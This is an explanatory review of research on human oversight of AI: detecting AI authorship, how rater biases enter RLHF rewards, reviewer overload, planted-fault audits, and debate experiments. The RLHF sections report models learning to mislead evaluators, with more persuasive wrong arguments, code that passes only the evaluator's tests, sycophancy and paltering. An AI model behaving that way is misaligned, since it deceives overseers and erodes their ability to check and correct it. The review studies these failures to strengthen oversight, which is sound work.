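People rated ChatGPT's replies higher whoever they thought had written them, but the ratings depended more on who they thought the author was than on who it actually was. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have liked a reply first and then assumed a therapist wrote it. Some experts also seem to infer the author from the quality of the writing. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, many who got the author wrong explained that they had underestimated the students or overestimated ChatGPT.

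### The penalty for disclosed AI use

Researchers can find out whether beliefs about the author change ratings by deciding at random what to tell each reader. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex. It was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback, and ChatGPT had written all four. People then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence. The scores below are in standardised units, where 0 is about average:

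| What people learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Learning that a chatbot wrote the email made people think much less of Alex, although the words were the same. People who learned nothing about the email's origin thought as highly of Alex as those who believed Alex had written it.

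Zhu and Molnar also estimated how strongly people suspected AI when they knew it was possible. If people's impression under uncertainty is an average of the other two impressions, weighted by how likely they think each author is, then:

chance of AI = (uncertain − human) / (AI − human) = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

Even after a reminder, people acted as if there were about a one-in-five chance that AI wrote the email. Without a reminder, the implied chance was roughly zero by the same formula. Yet 46% of these people had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

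*People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment with 654 people, which found the same pattern with text messages, a social media post and a dating profile. Molnar adds in The Conversation that people who often used AI were no more suspicious than anyone else when they had no information about the author. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty even for messages a person had written with AI assistance.

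As Molnar told Dolan, the experiments measured what people thought of the sender, not of the text, so the results are not evidence about oversight, though they are easy to misread that way. Thinking less of Alex is also partly reasonable, because a thank-you note that took no effort is weaker evidence of gratitude. That reasoning does not apply to a sum, because whether it is correct doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine did it.

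When people judge the work itself, the effect of knowing its source is less consistent. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians rated answers by doctors and by GPT-3. Three physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate, while six who didn't know rated both about equally. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated ChatGPT's advice more highly than human advice only if they didn't know it came from ChatGPT. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* reports that readers don't always prefer human text, particularly when they are unsure of the source.

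An overseer who marked down all AI work equally would shift their criterion but not improve their sensitivity.

### Weaknesses that both tasks share

A better argument for transfer starts with the reasons people judge origin badly and asks whether the same weaknesses affect their judgement of correctness.

Reliance on surface cues may carry over from judging origin to judging quality. Czech readers took readable text for human, and Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish judges treated slang as a sign of a human. People may judge advice in a similar way. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), 50 people in the UK who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from GPT-4o than from lawyers (7.2 against 6.7 out of 9). A repeat with 78 people found the same preference. A separate group could tell the two sources apart slightly better than chance, with a d′ of about 0.3.

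In one case, someone's father had a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted the name and described an offence of causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer suspected that the ticket concerned the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, whose Section 5 covers a different offence. A reader who knows no law and doesn't look it up can judge these answers only by how convincing they seem. But the researchers didn't check the accuracy of the advice, so we can't tell how often the preference was a mistake.

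Expertise, tools and time can reduce this reliance, because an overseer who can check the content doesn't need to trust the style. The Polish students noticed pseudoscience even in well-written conversations. But an easy check helps only if somebody does it. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, asked 103 people to judge answers to trick problems. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs €0.05, but the tempting answer is €0.10, which would make the bat cost €1.10 and the total €1.20.

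People accepted about half of the right answers and half of the tempting wrong ones, which gives a d′ slightly below zero. They accepted nearly all the answers to simple sums, but those answers were all correct, so we don't know whether people would have caught a wrong one.

Judges may also lean towards acceptance in both tasks. Readers of GPT-3's prose judged most texts to be human, and Zhu and Molnar's readers suspected nothing unless prompted. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, laypeople accepted 95% of GPT-3's more accurate medical answers as valid, but also 87% of its less accurate ones. If we count the less accurate answers as faulty, the hit rate is 13% and the false-alarm rate 5%. That gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.4, a strong lean towards acceptance. But the 87% overstates their credulity, because physicians had rated some of those answers as "maybe" accurate rather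 than inaccurate.

In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found some evidence that this lean is a trait of the person. "Trusting" participants tended to rate news as both human-written and legitimate, while "skeptical" ones tended to rate it as machine-made and fake. But the lean isn't universal. On the trick problems, c was close to zero, and physicians who knew that an answer came from AI judged it more harshly. Incentives could probably shift the lean too, for example if an organisation penalised overseers more for approving faulty work than for rejecting sound work.

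The finding that people are poor at recognizing their own errors is harder to carry over. Shekar and colleagues' participants guessed the origin of medical answers at about chance and were equally confident whether right or wrong. The Finnish judges who looked for signs of a personal life were less confident in their final verdicts, although those signs were more reliable clues than slang. But when people judged news headlines, their confidence did track their accuracy, so overseers' calibration about correctness should be tested separately.

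Lack of feedback comes from the working conditions rather than the judge, so it affects any overseer who never learns whether their verdicts were right. Feedback made Czech readers better at judging origin and helped students resist a bad advisor. An overseer who soon discovers their mistakes, such as a programmer who approves code and then sees it fail when it runs, has an advantage that most judges of origin lack.

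Scoring poorly at telling human from AI text gives reasons to expect trouble with judging correctness, though it doesn't predict a low score there. The reasons are strongest when laypeople judge fluent answers that they can't check and never learn the outcome.

### When origin matters in itself

Some oversight depends on knowing who produced something, and the experiments on origin apply directly to it. A developer who pays people to rate answers wants human preferences. If the raters paste the answers into a chatbot, the developer trains on a model's preferences instead. A journal that asks two people to review a paper gains less from the second review if both used the same chatbot, because they may repeat its mistakes. An investigator who questions a witness in writing needs to know that the witness wrote the replies.

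People in these positions have a reason to hide their use of AI, because disclosing it lowers trust. An article from the University of Arizona suggests that being found out later lowers trust even more. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that colleagues are unlikely to suspect AI use unless someone raises the possibility. An organisation that needs human judgement should therefore check that it is getting it, for instance by having raters explain some of their choices in person.

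### A direct test

None of these experiments shows whether people who are good at judging origin are also good at judging correctness. *Objection Overruled!* and Shekar and colleagues used different people for the two tasks. Hack and colleagues used the same people and the same abstracts, but the quality ratings could not be checked against correct answers. Also, with eight judges, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

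Researchers could test this directly by having the same judges decide whether a person or an AI wrote each answer and whether the answer is right. They could use 160 short answers to questions with known solutions, with 40 right and 40 wrong answers by people and 40 of each by an AI. Since both sources are right equally often, a judge can't use one verdict as a clue to the other. The questions should be hard enough that judges make mistakes, and the wrong answers should be plausible.

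Judges would first say whether each answer is right, without hearing that some came from AI. Some weeks later, they would see the answers again in a new order and say whether a person or AI wrote each one. The gap would reduce the influence of the earlier verdicts on the later ones. *Can AI Write MCQs?*, on exam questions for nurses, also put the quality ratings first so that guesses about origin wouldn't affect them.

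Each judge would then have a d′ for origin and another for correctness, and the researchers would correlate the two across judges. They should correlate the judges' response criteria separately, because a trusting judge may accept nearly everything in both tasks without being skilled at either.

Each judge has to give many verdicts, because noisy scores hide real correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of origin score × reliability of correctness score)

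In an experiment, Fabio and colleagues measured how much more often each person accepted answers labeled "ChatGPT" than answers labeled "computer". The reliability of that difference, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between judges, was only about 0.11.

Suppose judges' true d′ averages 0.5 in both tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Twenty items would give each score a reliability of about 0.44, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.22. With 160 items, reliability would be about 0.86 and the observed correlation about 0.43. About 200 judges would be enough to estimate a correlation near zero to within 0.14.

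A positive correlation might only reflect general reasoning ability. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, found that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were better at telling AI text from human text. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* cites studies from many countries in which people who did better on trick problems were also better at telling real news from fake. The researchers should therefore also measure reasoning and subject knowledge. If the correlation disappears once they account for these, an organisation could select overseers with an ordinary reasoning test and a subject test instead.

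Half the judges should also see each answer's true source while judging its correctness, as most overseers would. Comparing them with the other half would show whether knowing the source improves d′ or only shifts the criterion.

A strong correlation would justify using origin tests to help choose overseers. It wouldn't show how many faulty answers those overseers would miss, because everyone could score much higher on one task than on the other and still rank in the same order. Researchers could estimate that number from the average d′ for correctness, at least for questions like those in the test.

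## Relying on human ratings and human sign-off

Until researchers run such a test, the best evidence about overseers comes from people who already rate a model's answers or approve its output. A mistake that raters share can have wider effects than one wrong approval, because it can change how the model answers everyone.

### How a rater's mistake becomes part of the reward

Suppose raters tend to approve answers that cite statistics, without checking the figures. In RLHF, a reward model learns to predict the raters' verdicts from those verdicts alone, so it gives higher scores to answers with statistics. When developers train another model to earn high scores, that model learns to cite more statistics, real or invented. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that raters approved.

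Now suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers, 30% of plainly wrong ones and 60% of persuasively wrong ones. A model can answer in a plain style that is right 40% of the time, or in a persuasive style that is right 35% of the time. The approval rates are:

plain style: 0.40 × 90% + 0.60 × 30% = 54%

persuasive style: 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 60% = 70.5%

Training therefore favours the less accurate style. The plain style would have to be right 67.5% of the time to get as much approval as the persuasive one. A persuasive style that was never right would still get 60% approval, more than the plain style gets.

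These raters have some skill, since they approve correct answers 90% of the time, more often than either kind of wrong answer. Training therefore still pushes the model towards the right answer when it can work one out. But training rewards persuasion when the model can't find the right answer, because persuasion doubles the approval rate of a wrong answer.

### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

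Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to demonstrate this directly with human evaluators. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had known answers. Several people without a time limit had settled the reading questions, and a correct program had to pass an average of 34 tests.

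For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

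Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers measured correctness (how often the output was right), approval (how often evaluators thought it was right) and false positives (how often evaluators approved a wrong output). A false positive here is a missed fault, so the hit rate for faults is 100% minus the false positive rate.

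| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

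Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each case made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The evaluators also kept trying, since readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The outputs had become harder to fault. The earlier reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, while the later one defended the same answer throughout and invented more convincing evidence. The later programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own few tests. In one example, a later program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

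Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than the training method.

### Whether ordinary training would do the same

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the main objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that Wen and colleagues' code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model didn't get the passage at all. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so arguing more persuasively was about the only way to earn a higher score.

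Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in their rerun of the original setup.

This is strong evidence against one part of the original study, but Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and had no human evaluators. They point out that the software cut short about a third of the problems in the programming task, but they don't show how much this mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check long documents either, but their paper never mentions this.

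The finding that evaluators approved many more wrong outputs after RLHF still stands, but the objection weakens the claim that standard training would usually produce such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the published effects are too large. The danger is probably greatest on questions that the model can't answer and the raters can't check, which is also where developers most need oversight.

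*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some indirect support. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating from evaluators. On one of the paper's three question sets, the model also made far more unverified claims and did more paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). The ratings measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether anyone mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

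### Answers that agree with the user

Raters may also prefer an answer because it agrees with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training can magnify this preference. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief instead of correcting it.

In a simplified version of their model, all answers that agree with the user earn one reward and all answers that correct the user earn another. Training then changes the odds that the model agrees:

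new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap is the reward for agreeing with a false belief minus the reward for correcting it, and β is how hard developers push for reward. If raters prefer the answer that agrees 60% of the time, the usual reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time before training (odds of 1 to 4). With β at 5, the odds rise 7.6-fold to about 1.9 to 1, so this mild preference among raters leads the model to agree about 65% of the time.

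To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and had public reward models score them. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. When they chose from more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. So reward models often score corrections higher, and when they do, training makes a model less sycophantic.

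Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at 20%. They prove that this is the smallest change to the training result that stops sycophancy from increasing, but they haven't tested it in a full training run. The penalty also requires software that reliably detects agreement, and a model might learn to agree in ways the software misses.

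Choosing different raters might be simpler. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. Chatbot Arena collects its ratings this way. Nobody has tested the idea, but a developer could by having a second group rate the same answers.

Raters who contradict themselves are another source of error. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two sets of RLHF ratings. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so they didn't cancel out. The new majority isn't necessarily right, but developers can find such raters with little effort by showing people some items twice.

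### Giving raters help from AI

AI systems can also help raters check answers, for instance by writing critiques that point out possible faults. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. But a critique is another AI argument and can be wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation with the answer might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having a rater.

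In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help avoid this. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, some with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. The researchers measured the assistant's confidence by running it 50 times and counting how often it gave the same verdict. The important test was on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was low.

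Raters were right about these sentences 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the assistant's search results and quotations from web pages. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the others. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the assistant was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall, the fuller help brought no significant gain.

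Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise taking a majority vote among raters who had seen the evidence. This method was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. People had to judge only about 15% of them.

In a later round, raters were more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A developer who gives raters an assistant therefore has to keep testing whether it helps.

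Jain and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques. CriticGPT outperformed individual people, and people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A developer may still want a person involved in case the critic is deliberately misleading.

Whatever help raters get, developers can have experts check a random sample of answers, with no time limit, to watch for the pattern that Wen and colleagues found. If raters approve more answers from one version of a model to the next while the experts' verdicts stay the same, the model may only be getting better at winning approval. A quick look by the developers is a poor substitute, because the same answers can fool them too.

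### What gets past a reviewer

Most work submitted for sign-off is usually sound. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 (2%) are faulty. The reviewer catches 60% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. That means the reviewer catches 12 faulty outputs and misses 8, but also flags 98 of the 980 sound outputs, so only 12 of the 110 flagged outputs are faulty.

The review still cuts the share of faulty items among approved outputs from 2% to 0.9%. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a fault does. Somebody also has to investigate 110 flags to find 12 faults, and may start to dismiss flags after so many false alarms.

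These rates are not unusually bad. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At that detection rate, about 11 of the 20 faults would pass.

The experts didn't always act on the errors they noticed, either. They generally agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct assessments, but they changed their own ratings about as often in both cases (21% and 17% of the time). A sign-off scheme should therefore take a reviewer's doubts into account, for example by holding back any item the reviewer doesn't clearly approve.

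### When volume grows faster than reviewers' time

AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. Suppose the 1,000 outputs become 3,000 and the reviewer has no extra time. If the reviewer still caught the same share of faults, three times as many would pass. But a reviewer with a third of the time per item will probably look less closely, and may object less often, since each objection takes time to write. The last column shows the results if the reviewer catches 40% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs.

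| | 1,000 outputs | 3,000 outputs, same care | 3,000 outputs, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Faults caught | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Faults that pass | 8 | 24 | 36 |
| Flags in total | 110 | 330 | 171 |
| Share of flags that are real | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Share of approved outputs that are faulty | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

The hurried reviewer misses more than four times as many faults as before, but a larger share of the reviewer's flags point to real faults. A manager who looked only at the flags would think the reviewer had improved.

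Software companies have already faced this problem. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before and handled most of the extra work by approving changes without comment.

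Despite this, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes. Perhaps the reviews that disappeared had rarely caught anything, or the company's AI reviewers, which covered 84% of changes by the end, made up for them. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices that it is bad, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Their results are good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but much weaker evidence that it didn't decline at all.

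Many code reviewers say they have become less thorough since AI began writing code. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI wrote code, 47% said they more often fell short of the review they wanted to do, while 19% said this happened less often. Fifty-six percent found reviewing more draining. These are self-reports, and only 9% of those invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole company.

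Newman and colleagues also interviewed 24 developers. One said that reviewers used to look less closely at code from colleagues who usually got it right, but can no longer rely on that record because they can't tell how much of the code the colleague has read. In the survey, 49% said that code authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said less often.

A similar decline may be happening in public AI research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that changes that showed signs of AI use typically got human review about 8 percentage points less often than changes that didn't. The gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors equally, so a few very productive contributors may account for most of it.

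An organisation in this position can limit how much work it accepts for review or ask authors to do more checking first. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated such measures among the most helpful, along with better organisational support for reviewers. According to He and colleagues, organisations should decide in advance which items may go through without human review. Otherwise, hurried reviewers will in effect make that choice themselves by approving items without properly reviewing them.

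### Explanations that come with the answer

Reviewers who are short of time may turn to the AI's own explanation of its answer. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, such explanations led people to rely on the AI more but did not make them more accurate. People who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to trust it, but the explanations seemed to weaken that sense.

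Only the neutrally worded explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI. The extremely persuasive ones may have put some people off, and they also made people slower to decide, even though the timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared. Among people who saw either persuasive version, 23% were more accurate than the AI, compared with 31% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

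Together with Jain and colleagues' results, this suggests that reviewers should see the evidence for an answer before an argument for it. An organisation can withhold the AI's explanation until the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. It could then compare first and final verdicts on items with known answers, to see whether explanations correct more mistakes than they cause.

Zhang and colleagues propose that reviewers ignore how convincing an explanation is and accept an answer only after it passes a series of small checks. Suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a fault, and the reviewer wrongly sees a fault in 1% of checks. About 3% of faulty answers and 95% of sound ones would pass all five checks in a series of five. If each check had only a 5% chance of exposing a fault, the reviewer would need 59 checks to let through fewer than 5% of faulty answers, and would also reject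 about 45% of sound ones. The method therefore depends on finding checks that are easy to do and likely to expose a fault.

This argument is mathematical, and nobody has yet tested it with human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts varied so much that the combined result was unreliable.

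### Checking the reviewers

An organisation can estimate what share of faults its reviewers miss by planting faults in the work and counting how many they catch. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted faults, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Narrowing that to within five percentage points either way takes about 370 planted faults. Somebody must also remove the planted faults before anyone uses the work.

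If reviewers catch most planted faults but customers or later audits keep finding real ones, the planted faults are no longer a fair test. They are probably too easy or of the wrong kind. Missing information deserves particular attention. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting something from the paper.

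Planted faults also let the organisation tell reviewers straight away what they missed. It should also tell them which sound items they flagged, or they may learn to flag more. If catches and false alarms rise together, the feedback has probably made reviewers more suspicious without making them more skilled. It is also a bad sign if reviewers improve only on the kinds of fault they have already seen.

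AI tools can catch many errors, especially in combination. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, and combining many systems could leave a person with a long list of them. Tools may not relieve the pressure on reviewers either. In Newman and colleagues' survey, people who used AI for reviewing were no less likely to struggle with the volume, although 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews. A tool is doing harm if reviewers who have it miss more of the faults it overlooks than reviewers who work without it.

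A second reviewer can help in two ways, depending on the rule for combining verdicts. Suppose both reviewers catch 60% of faults, wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs and make their mistakes independently. These are the results for 1,000 outputs with 20 faults:

| | One reviewer | Two, either can flag | Two, both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that pass | 8 | about 3 | about 13 |
| Flags in total | 110 | about 203 | about 17 |
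| Share of flags that are real | 11% | 8% | 42% |

Letting either reviewer block an item makes sense when a missed fault would do serious harm. Requiring both to object saves time on false alarms but lets through more faults than a single reviewer would.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers overlook the same things or if one can see the other's verdict. If each catches 60% of planted faults and they miss faults independently, about 16% of the faults will get past both. If 30% get past both, the second reviewer has raised the catch rate only from 60% to 70%, and the organisation might gain more from someone with different training or from a tool that looks for different faults.

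## Using human judges in AI debates

A reviewer who can't find the faults in an AI's work could ask a second AI to look for them. In a debate, the second AI wins if it convinces the judge that the first is wrong, so it has an incentive to look hard. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to supervise AI on questions that people can't judge unaided. Debate can only work if the judge recognises a good objection.

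### How debate is meant to reward honesty

The two AIs take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and developers reward that AI. The AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, but experimenters usually assign them opposite answers to test whether the honest side wins.

The method rests on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but if two professionals play on from it, the novice can count the score at the end.

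They also make the argument mathematically. Suppose H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge accepts answer x to question q after hearing objection y. The first debater can win if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that some answer survives every possible objection. Each further turn adds another "some" or "every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters and enough turns, a judge who makes only quick checks could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, even if the computer would need an enormous amount of time.

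One example is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, but suppose a liar says 78,499. The liar must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be false. The honest debater points to a false one, and the liar must then split that half and give counts for its two parts. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

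In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if not. These results may not carry over to human judges, because neither debater could lie about a pixel and the program had no prior beliefs that could bias its judgment.

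People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which Irving and colleagues call belief bias. This is a particular problem in a debate, which follows a single line of argument, because the honest side may rely on a claim that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't. Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), also questioned whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deception.

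### Experiments with a hidden text

Irving and colleagues suggested creating a knowledge gap between debaters and judge by giving the debaters information that the judge can't see. Many later experiments did this with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages.

Early results with human judges were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate in one or two turns, which didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Debate then beat consultancy, in which one side argues for an assigned answer, but only when the debaters were skilled people. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate didn't help when GPT-4 did the debating.

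Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't see. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as Irving and colleagues' assumption predicts. Human judges also did better than AI judges in every version of the experiment.

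Part of this success may come from hiding the text from the judges. Someone who knows nothing about a story learns a lot from any genuine quotation, so a debate can help just by revealing the relevant passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage too. An overseer who has all the documents but can't follow the reasoning may therefore gain less from debate than these experiments suggest.

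Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker AI models as stand-ins for human judges. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, such as mathematics and logic, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

### People judging unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues tested human judges by relying on the debaters' greater knowledge rather than on a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Across five experiments, they analysed 507 people's decisions.

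Each person first chose between two general statements about a topic, one true and one false. Roughly half chose the false one. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the choice was whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, or had paid for research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.

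Next, most participants read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The debater defending the true statement about supersonic flight mentioned Concorde, the British-French passenger jet. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants in the consultancy group instead questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements. Everyone then chose again.

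| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Panels of three, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58 | 68 |
| Panels of three, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 | 68 |

Of the 92 people in the main debate group, 19 switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. Of the 80 in the consultancy group, who heard from a single AI, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. The single AI changed more people's answers than the debaters did, but about equally in both directions, as one-sided persuaders did in the quiz experiments. It also raised people's confidence the most.

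The judges' accuracy after the debate was still only 57.6%. With 92 judges, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so they may have been no better than chance. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 35 kept it. Only 44% of those who began with the false general belief ended with the right answer, compared with 70% of those who began with the true one.

The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than it appears from the table. The debate group started ten points lower, perhaps by chance, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' changes differ by about 19 points, with a margin of error of about 17. No group answered twice without reading anything in between, so it is unclear how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

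The third row of the table reports a test of whether people learned something general. After a debate on one point, they answered a question about another point in the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but this could easily be due to chance.

Judges' confidence was a better guide to their accuracy here than in many experiments on identifying AI text. After reading a debate, judges gave just over a quarter of their verdicts with a confidence of 85 or more. Those verdicts were right 75% of the time, compared with about 56% for the rest. Sending the less confident verdicts to an expert would therefore catch more mistakes than sending the same number chosen at random, although a quarter of the most confident verdicts would still be wrong.

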